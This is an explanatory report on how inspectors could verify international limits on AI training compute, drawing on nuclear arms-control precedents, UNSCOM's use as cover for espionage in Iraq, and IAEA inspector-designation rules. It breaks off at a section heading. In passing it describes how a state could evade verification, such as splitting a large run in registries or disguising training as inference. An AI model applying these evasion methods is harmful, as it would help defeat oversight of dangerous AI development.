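# Inspector access and designation rights in the verification of AI compute and training runs

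## What would inspectors of AI computing check?

The largest AI models are trained in buildings full of specialised chips. Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the largest training projects, or at least monitor them, and rivals who signed such an agreement would want to check on one another. The simplest way is inspection, in which outsiders visit the site, look at the equipment and compare it with what the owner has declared. The host state, where the inspection takes place, will want a say over who comes, where they go and what instruments they bring. How much control it can have without making the inspection ineffective depends on what the inspectors need to find out.

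### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, which are kept by the thousand in data centres, buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above the same figure, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

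A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model. Its output is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most proposals would restrict large training runs but not inference, which is awkward because most chips that can do one can do the other. A state may say that its chips only run inference for users. Checking that claim is one of three main goals of verification in MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building powerful AI under present conditions.

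Ansari gives the usual reasons for inspecting chips rather than software: large training runs need facilities that draw a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. Even so, inspectors would start without a complete list of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified, in a search confined to large sites, held only 15% of the total.

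No treaty providing for the inspection of AI computing was in force at the start of December 2026. In April, Ansari placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent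 says*, 2026). None of these steps gives inspectors the right to enter a data centre, a right that so far exists only in proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are inspections of a suspected site, usually at another state's request.

### The inspection tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the job into checking that declared uses of compute are true and permitted, and finding any undeclared use. Counting the chips helps with both, so most schemes begin there.

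*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each state reports where its AI data centres are and which chips they hold. A registry keeps the list current, and inspectors must visit in person to check whether a random sample of the listed chips is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the inspection routine for chips that American firms sell abroad. The company first sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. Inspectors then read serial numbers from a sample, compare them with the inventory, take time-stamped photographs and report any discrepancy.

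A serial-number sticker is weak evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check their escorts' credentials, test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A cryptographic key built into a chip can provide stronger proof of its identity when the chip is switched on.

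Some checks don't require inspectors to visit the data centre. Fixed cameras can monitor the hall, or staff can carry a camera around it while a remote auditor tells them which rack to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such video checks as moderate, compared with high for on-site inspection and low for a review of shipping papers alone. They also suggest that the verifier pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They rate this method highly too, at least for checking whether the chips are in the right country, but it would not show what the chips had been used for.

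Inspectors could check how a data centre's chips are connected. In large-scale training, many chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, known as gradients, which requires very fast links. Generating text with a trained model requires far less communication outside the group of chips running it. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods, so that the pods cannot share gradients quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors on site would examine the cables and network equipment, and cameras would then show whether anyone had rewired them, all without anyone having to see code. However, the same limits could block permitted work with images or video, and a training method that needs less communication might still work within them.

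Even a perfect count of the declared chips would miss any in an undeclared room, so inspectors need to be able to move about the building and look for hidden rooms. They can use electricity readings to judge whether a search is worthwhile. In what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, the inspector works out how much power the declared chips should draw and compares that with what the site actually draws. They put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a thousand hidden H100s would add only about 1%. A surplus that small is easy to miss in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. Whole sites that a state has not declared are a harder problem, because inspectors can't act until satellites, intelligence services or informants give them grounds to suspect a site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10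 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. As dangerous training comes to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail.

Inspectors can check usage records without a visit. Companies that rent out computing already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing. Ansari rates these logs as usable today but notes that they omit machines firms run for themselves. Scher and Thiergart distinguish a brief registry, which lists the model, whether the job was training or inference, and its size, from a full transcript, which holds everything someone would need to repeat the run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights. A state can easily falsify the registry by entering one large run as many small ones.

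Good records let verifiers account for a data centre's compute. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over thirty days. If verifiers can confirm how 7 million of those hours were used, at most 200,000 remain for anything else, and they can then consider whether a prohibited run would fit into them. Real accounts are less exact, partly because chips often repeat operations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have actually used 50% more.

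A verifier can test whether the transcript is genuine by re-running a sample of it. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats a short stretch of the declared training on other machines and checks that the result matches the record. This takes far less compute than the original run, and no inspector has to be in the host's data centre. But it requires the fullest records, and a separate computing site that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the method would be ready in one to five years and the trusted site in one to six. They also warn that a government might come to guard these records as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

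Measuring power and network traffic requires installed devices and visits to fit them. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in settings where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and a state could probably tolerate training 20% more slowly to make it resemble inference. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose letting an inspector read the code once, while the host runs its approved jobs, and recording the power and traffic those jobs produce. The inspector would then only watch for departures from that pattern.

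A power meter reveals little, but a tap on the links between chips, one of the devices Baker and colleagues consider, could reveal a great deal because the model's own data pass through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data instead at the point where the data centre's clusters connect to the outside world. Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, which need hardly any technology.

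### Who the inspectors could be

Most of the precedents come from nuclear arms control, above all from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its 35-member Board of Governors approves safeguards agreements and rules on whether states have kept to them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on the IAEA document INFCIRC/153, a state without nuclear weapons accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of plants and keep watch with cameras and seals. Under this approach, inspections of declared facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement modelled on INFCIRC/540 of 1997, gives the agency more information and access to more places. Mauricio Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that it also makes it much easier politically to visit a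 suspect site.

An AI agreement could use the IAEA's staff, but it has other options. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes three models. In the first, called party-on-party inspection, states inspect each other. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the second, a treaty creates its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. In the third, the parties delegate the work to an existing organisation, such as the IAEA.

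*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts the 99 verification mechanisms in a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University by who carries them out. The mechanisms date from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) are party-on-party. In multilateral agreements, 53% are party-on-party, 26% rely on a body created by the treaty and 21% rely on an existing body. Because these are shares of mechanisms, a treaty with many mechanisms counts for more than a treaty with one.

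The number of agreements behind the 99 mechanisms is less certain. Chennery and colleagues give 31, as do Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Quantify*, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a June 2025 release added agreements, but that does not explain the difference, because all three teams used the database at the same research event in April 2026. The figure of 31 looks safer because two of the three teams give it. The percentages are unaffected, since both sets are based on the same 99 mechanisms and agree with each other.

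On this record, an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably rely on American and Chinese inspectors, and a wider one might well use an institution for at least part of the work. The choice affects what inspectors can do. Institutions run only 21% of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, and Chennery and colleagues find that institutional inspectors tend to receive access to broader areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. When Wan and colleagues scored agreements for the intensity of their verification, three treaties between Washington and Moscow ranked highest. They attribute this to political symmetry, meaning that each side was as eager to inspect as the other. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came fourth, so inspection by an institution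 need not be weak.

### What the host can control

Whichever body sends the inspectors, the host state can control them in three ways. It can control who inspects through designation, the procedure by which a named individual becomes an accepted inspector for that state. It can control which rooms inspectors enter, how soon and by what route, and what it covers up beforehand. It can also control which devices inspectors bring or leave on site, who builds those devices, and what data they send out. How far inspectors are exposed to each kind of control depends on the task.

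| Task | What it needs | Where the host's control matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Person on site; cameras between visits | Person and place |
| Checking connections | Person on site, then cameras | Place |
| Looking for undeclared rooms | Person on site; power readings help | Place |
| Reading usage records | Records only | None of the three, but the host writes the records |
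| Re-running declared work | Full records and a trusted computing site | Instrument: the machines that repeat the work |
| Measuring power and traffic | Installed devices; visits to fit and check them | Instrument |

A host's right to reject individual inspectors may matter more for AI than it did for nuclear material, because an inspectorate that struggles to recruit has few replacements to offer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

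Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet, and in 2024 they put secure location-reporting chips at least two years away. An agreement reached before such tools are ready would rely on inspectors visiting data centres, so a host that restricted who the inspectors were or where they could go would limit the main source of evidence. Later, sealed devices could do more of the checking, and the host would have fewer visitors to object to but more reason to worry about what the devices record.

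## Why would a host state keep inspectors out?

A state that is cheating will want to keep inspectors out, but a compliant state may too. An inspector who confirms that a building holds no forbidden equipment also learns where its entrances, guards and power lines are, which would help the inspector's government if it ever wanted to rob or bomb the building. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. They quote a 1951 CIA report warning that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets.

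### When no level of inspection suits both sides

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let their rivals inspect their arms. Arms are expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing on whatever balance an arms race would have left them with. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

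In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to notice. In each period B can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of obtaining a new weapon. A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is lower if A has only its spies and satellites and higher if B admits inspectors. If A catches B, the deal ends and the two fall back on an arms race or a war. B keeps to the deal as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

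The right-hand side is B's temptation, which is the chance of getting the weapon times what the weapon would add, minus the cost of trying. *W* is B's position with the weapon, and *V* is its position after punishment. On the left, *S* is everything the deal saves the two sides, which is the most that A could offer B as a reward and then take away. The square bracket is the chance that A finds out, either because the weapon appears or because monitoring catches the attempt first. The factor *δ*, below 1, discounts the future. Coe and Vaynman call the smallest *τ* that satisfies the inequality the transparency requirement. It is higher for weapons that are quick to build or decisive in war.

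Sometimes a state's own intelligence is enough to check whether a rival is keeping an arms agreement. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspectors, because no shipyard could build a battleship unnoticed. Where intelligence falls short, the host state has to let inspectors in. If inspectors could learn only whether the host was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, since both sides would save the cost of competing.

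In practice inspectors learn other things, and A's prospects in a war improve as B opens further. Past some point A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and B can anticipate this. No division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal if what A could expect to get from attacking B while B is open, plus what B could expect to get from ending access and then arming, exceeds the total they have to share. The security requirement is the highest *τ* at which the sum does not exceed that total.

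A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the least openness that reassures A is no more than what is safe for B. Otherwise, no level of inspection suits both sides, although both would gain from an agreement. The nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 looked much like this. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The two countries had other disagreements, but the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

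An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. Two states, A and B, agree not to train any model with more than a certain number of FLOP, and A wants to check on B. B would gain 30 points from a secret training run if A missed it and lose 20 points if A found out. B will therefore comply only if the chance of discovery is at least 60%, the point at which the expected loss (0.6 × 20) equals the expected gain (0.4 × 30). The agreement is worth 10 points to A, so A will keep to it as long as it would gain less than 10 points by using whatever else its inspectors learn for a theft or an attack.

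| What B allows | Chance that A finds a secret run | Value to A of what else it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; A uses satellites and spies | 20% | 0 |
| Counting chips in declared halls | 45% | 4 |
| Walking through the whole building as well | 65% | 8 |
| Reading full training records as well | 90% | 25 |

Only the third arrangement works for both sides. Suppose that B's military intelligence service rents a floor of the building, so that a walk through it is worth 14 points to A. None of the arrangements works any longer, even though A's suspicion and B's honesty haven't changed. B could rescue the agreement by moving the intelligence service elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible as good practice.

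Neither the example nor the basic model includes false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms changes little, but that a high rate makes any deal harder to sustain because an honest state may be punished anyway. This matters for AI because an inspector may struggle to tell training from inference.

### What makes the trade-off worse

Other secrets at the same site make the trade-off worse, as in the case of the rented floor. It also gets worse when the target is small, quick to make or easy to mistake for something innocent, because inspectors then have to look harder. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have developed this idea for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and Daley applies it to AI. They use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, which determines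 how much inspection an agreement needs. "Integration" is how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces, and it determines how much an inspection reveals.

A host state may keep inspectors out of a large data centre because they might learn something about every organisation that uses it. Daley places large AI computing sites between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons in factories that may also hold unrelated trade secrets. A large computing site is conspicuous and uses a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Nuclear precedents should be applied with care because a uranium enrichment plant, though it can also serve peaceful or military ends, stands apart from most of the economy, so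 its inspectors learn little about anything else.

A host may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in British protection. An AI power with fewer working chips than its rivals suppose would have a similar reason to refuse inspections. It could not hide the shortage by covering up equipment, because the inspectors would be there to establish how many chips it had.

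Open societies have the same worries. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that better procedures can soften the trade-off. The new procedures don't fully explain the treaty's success, however, because Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence.

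### The UN inspectors in Iraq

Iraq is the best-documented case in which a host's fear of spying came true. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work there in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify the destruction of Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. It depended on governments for experts and equipment. Iraq said that hostile powers were using UNSCOM to spy, and it temporarily expelled the American inspectors in 1997. Accusations of American interference were circulating by the summer of 1998, and in early 1999 journalists described two separate eavesdropping operations.

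UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first eavesdropping operation. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried ordinary commercial radio equipment that picked up the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. The recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The purpose was to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The former inspector Scott Ritter said in an article republished by the Global Policy Forum that the United States took over the operation in March 1998. After that, only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the system, according to Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*.

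The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans gave the results that concerned disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, but kept other material. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between the two, since the organisations that hid its weapons also guarded its president.

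The second operation had no such excuse. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that it used UNSCOM's cameras, which came to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that could intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM had no use for these conversations and, by Gellman's account, its chairmen did not know that anyone was recording them. Some of its technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes passed overhead, but couldn't find the source.

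The evidence for the second operation is somewhat weaker, because Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, found the story hard to believe. He said Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. But in March, American spokesmen declined to repeat their January denial that the US had placed agents on UN teams.

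Accounts also differ on how far the United States used inspection data to choose targets. American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. William Arkin wrote in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999) that the files UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis of the files that pilots and missile crews used. Arkin had the target list and had spoken or written to almost a dozen officers and analysts. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 were linked to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that a White House spokesman insisted no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used to undermine the regime. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during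 a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, though he offered no proof for some of his allegations.

The State Department's spokesman argued that Iraq set no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Iraq had accepted UNSCOM under duress, after losing a war. But the technique Gellman describes needed only a government willing to lend skilled technicians and an inspectorate too short of skills to refuse them or check their work. An AI inspectorate could easily be in that position. A UN panel addressed this weakness in March 1999, when it recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors, according to the Acronym Institute.

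### Iran's objections

Iran has raised similar objections to inspections of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and has kept the IAEA out of them. In November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes, particularly on nuclear facilities. In a letter to the agency, Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It asked the agency to keep its work confidential and to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what the agency knew.

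The reward puts a price on information that inspectors hold, and a host can't tell which of them might be tempted, though the reward does not show that any inspector has leaked anything. The agency's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires it to take every precaution to protect confidential information and forbids it to pass on what it learns, with narrow exceptions. These include reporting to its Board of Governors, whose members are states. The Associated Press had seen the agency's confidential report on Iran by the day the agency sent it to member states. That report summarized a dispute and was far less sensitive than the plan of an enrichment plant, but the episode shows how little control the agency has over a document once governments have it.

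Iran also complains that inspections could expose its sites to attack. Even if no inspector leaked anything, a published finding that a particular site held enriched uranium could be enough to make it a target. The agency has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, but it cannot guarantee that the sites they visit won't be bombed.

### What an AI data centre could give away

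Baker and colleagues say that models, data and code are the information that most needs protection during verification. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will also use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. A host would also want to protect the design of its equipment and the weak points of the site. An inspector could memorize some of these secrets but would need a device or a connection to the computers to take others.

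| Secret | What a person could take away by sight or memory | What would need a device or a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing useful | A copy of the whole model |
| Training methods | Main ideas and settings, from a screen or an interview | The complete code and logs |
| Chip and network design | Makers, numbers and layout of racks, cables and cooling | Circuits and internal software, perhaps from a stolen chip |
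| Customers' data | Customers' names, from labels or screens | The data themselves |
| Military workloads | Signs that they exist, such as guards or locked areas | What they compute |
| Weak points of the site | Entrances, transformers, cooling and backup power | Flaws in the computer network |

The model's weights may be the most valuable item, and nobody could memorise them. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. But someone who could connect a drive or tap the right cable for long enough might copy them all, so a host would fear a carelessly installed network tap more than an observant visitor.

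An inspector could carry a training method out in memory, because a valuable idea may fit into a sentence. An accountant who saw it on a screen would probably miss it, but an engineer from a rival laboratory might recognise it at once. That engineer would also be among the people best able to notice a disguised training run, so the host has the most reason to reject the inspectors the agency most needs. A retired engineer or one from a neutral country might be less of a threat, but would still remember what they saw.

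A host state may object that inspectors would learn the site's physical weak points, which an attacker could exploit without understanding AI. Any visitor can note where the electrical transformers are, though satellite images may already show some of this. A host that objects on this ground should therefore be able to say what an inspector would learn that satellite images don't show.

Records that look harmless can also reveal more than either side intended. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use. The host must also consider what better AI systems might later extract from data it hands over today. Daley warns of a vicious circle in which the host restricts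 the data, the inspecting side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the host grows more afraid of spying.

Rejecting an inspector mainly protects information that the inspector could remember. Preventing copying and interception depends more on who controls the equipment, including any devices designed to keep secrets from the inspectors. Both the choice of inspector and control of the equipment matter when an inspector installs something. The Iraqis could have watched the American technicians without detecting the threat, which was in the relay stations the technicians left behind.

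### What a refusal tells the inspector

A cheating state can give every one of these reasons too. Iraq obstructed inspectors at first to hide violations and later to protect the regime. For years after the Gulf War it concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and much of this came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended the programmes but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the later obstruction to fear for the regime's safety. Almost all the blocked visits concerned palaces and security offices, and in captured recordings Saddam Hussein and senior officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not have examined one activity without seeing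 the other.

Senior American officials and Butler took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Butler told Daniel Pipes in December 1999 that Saddam Hussein's basic aim had always been to keep the ability to make them. He was partly right, since Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, but it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to establish, because a government that meant to rearm later had its own reasons to avoid permanent inspection.

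A refusal is weak evidence of cheating when honest states often refuse too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating. If cheating states refuse a certain visit nine times in ten, and honest states with secrets to protect refuse it six times in ten, a refusal raises the estimate only to 27%. If the inspectors offered terms so safe that honest states refused just one time in ten, while cheating states still refused nine times in ten, a refusal would raise the estimate to 69%. Protecting the host's secrets therefore helps the inspectors too, because it gives honest states fewer reasons to refuse and so makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

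An agreement can also attach consequences to a refusal without settling what the refusal proves. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define non-cooperation as a breach of procedure, or presume that it indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption would deter cheats from using secrecy as a pretext, but it would be unfair to a host that refused inspectors who really were spying. The parties would need to agree in advance which objections a host may raise and what it must offer the inspectors instead.

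## May a state refuse an individual inspector?

Most inspection agreements let a state refuse an individual inspector without giving a reason. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can reject a proposed inspector, or one it accepted years ago, and the agency must then propose someone else. The state faces consequences only if it refuses so many people that inspections suffer. Agreements differ more on what happens when a state doesn't respond to a proposal, and on whether it can still object once it knows an inspection is coming.

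Designation determines only whether someone already employed by the inspectorate may work in a particular state. An inspector whom one state refuses therefore keeps the job and can still visit the others.

### From consultation to consent

Article XII of the IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*, provides for inspectors whom the agency designates "after consultation with the State or States concerned". This wording does not give states a veto, so the agency could send an inspector despite a state's objection. But the article applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards, so states could bargain for better terms before admitting inspectors.

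*The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a memorandum from the IAEA's Board of Governors, contains a procedure for accepting or refusing individual inspectors that later agreements have largely kept. The Director General, who heads the agency, sends the state the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade with a certificate of qualifications, and holds any consultations the state asks for. The state has 30 days to reply. If it objects, then or at any later time, the Director General must propose a replacement. If the state keeps refusing and the Director General thinks this would impede inspections, he may take the matter to the Board.

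The Board meant the memorandum as a guide for negotiators, and its terms took legal effect only when a state signed an agreement that contained them. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the IAEA's rulebook for safeguards on particular plants and materials, also takes legal effect only through such agreements. Agreements usually cite the 1961 version of the inspector rules, known as the Inspectors Document.

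Some governments wanted hosts to have more than a veto. Under one proposal put to the Board in 1960, a host could have required the agency to include an inspector chosen by the host. A country that had supplied the nuclear material or equipment could have done the same. Another proposal would have allowed only regular agency officials to serve as inspectors. The Board put off a decision on both. Under INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, the host can instead send its own officials to accompany the inspectors, provided the officials don't delay or impede the inspectors.

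### The procedure in INFCIRC/153

Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 turned the practice of 1960 into an explicit duty. The agency "shall secure the consent of the State" to each designation. Under paragraph 85, the Director General writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars, and the state has 30 days to answer. The Director General may then designate each official the state has accepted.

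A state that ignores the letter breaks its duty to reply, but the model agreement does not treat silence as acceptance. The Director General can designate only people whom the state has accepted, so a slow reply can hold up an inspector whether or not the delay is deliberate.

INFCIRC/153 makes a limited exception for the start of an agreement, when the agency needs inspectors quickly to check the state's first declaration of its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The two sides should complete these designations within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force. If that looks impossible, inspectors are to be designated for these tasks temporarily. The paragraph that sets out this exception doesn't explain how a temporary designation fits with the state's right to consent, so a determined state could still argue about it.

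Neither paragraph requires the state to give a reason. The agency must disclose each candidate's nationality, so a state can refuse someone on that ground alone without saying so. A state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, since paragraph 9 allows an objection "at any other time after a designation has been made". When a state asks for the withdrawal of a designation, the Director General must confirm the withdrawal immediately. The agreement provides for no waiting period and does not give the inspector a hearing.

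A state can therefore object to an inspector shortly before an inspection. When the agency announces a routine inspection, usually a day or a week ahead depending on the plant, it must name the inspectors, and no specific rule in the model agreement forbids the state from objecting to one of them then. The agency could reply that the state has a general duty to let inspectors do their work effectively, and it might have a replacement ready. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections unannounced, which gives the state no opportunity to object beforehand.

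The host state can also use visas to keep an inspector out. Paragraph 86 requires it to grant or renew visas for designated inspectors "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. A state that wanted to avoid an open refusal could therefore accept an inspector and then take months to process the visa.

In practice, most states accept proposed inspectors by not replying and write back only to refuse someone, according to an IAEA (2014) guide for states on facilitating its verification activities. The IAEA calls accepting the inspectors it proposes good practice, because a large enough pool makes visits easier to plan. Treating silence as consent is hard to reconcile with paragraph 85, but the guide is mainly for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and under the protocol silence does count as acceptance. The IAEA also says the guide has no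 legal status. A state without a protocol could insist that its silence was not consent, and the text of its agreement would support it.

### When refusals become a violation

A state breaks no rule by refusing one inspector. Under paragraph 9, the Board may consider a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors if the refusals would impede inspections and the Director General refers the matter to it. The paragraph sets no number of refusals, so the test is their effect on inspections. Refusing ten people might do no harm if the state had one small reactor and accepted five others who could do the job, but it could cause serious trouble if the state had a large nuclear industry.

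The agency must show that inspections would suffer, but need not show that the state acted in bad faith. The Board therefore does not have to judge whether a state's fear of a particular person is genuine, which it could seldom do. But a state can also refuse people on flimsy grounds as long as enough acceptable inspectors remain.

Once a case reaches the Board, paragraph 9 provides only for "appropriate action", but other parts of the agreement give the Board more definite powers. If the Board decides that a step by the state is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even during a dispute over the rules. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council and use the other measures in the Statute, which include cutting off the agency's assistance. The Board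 must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

The state can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement, and can take part in the discussion. Most unsettled disputes can go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. But the state cannot use arbitration to challenge a Board finding that verification has failed. These procedures are slow and cumbersome for an ordinary dispute over which inspectors the state will accept, and the Board's members are governments with their own reasons for confronting the state or leaving it alone. The agency therefore has good reason to find a substitute inspector before it makes a formal complaint.

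### How the Additional Protocol changed the default

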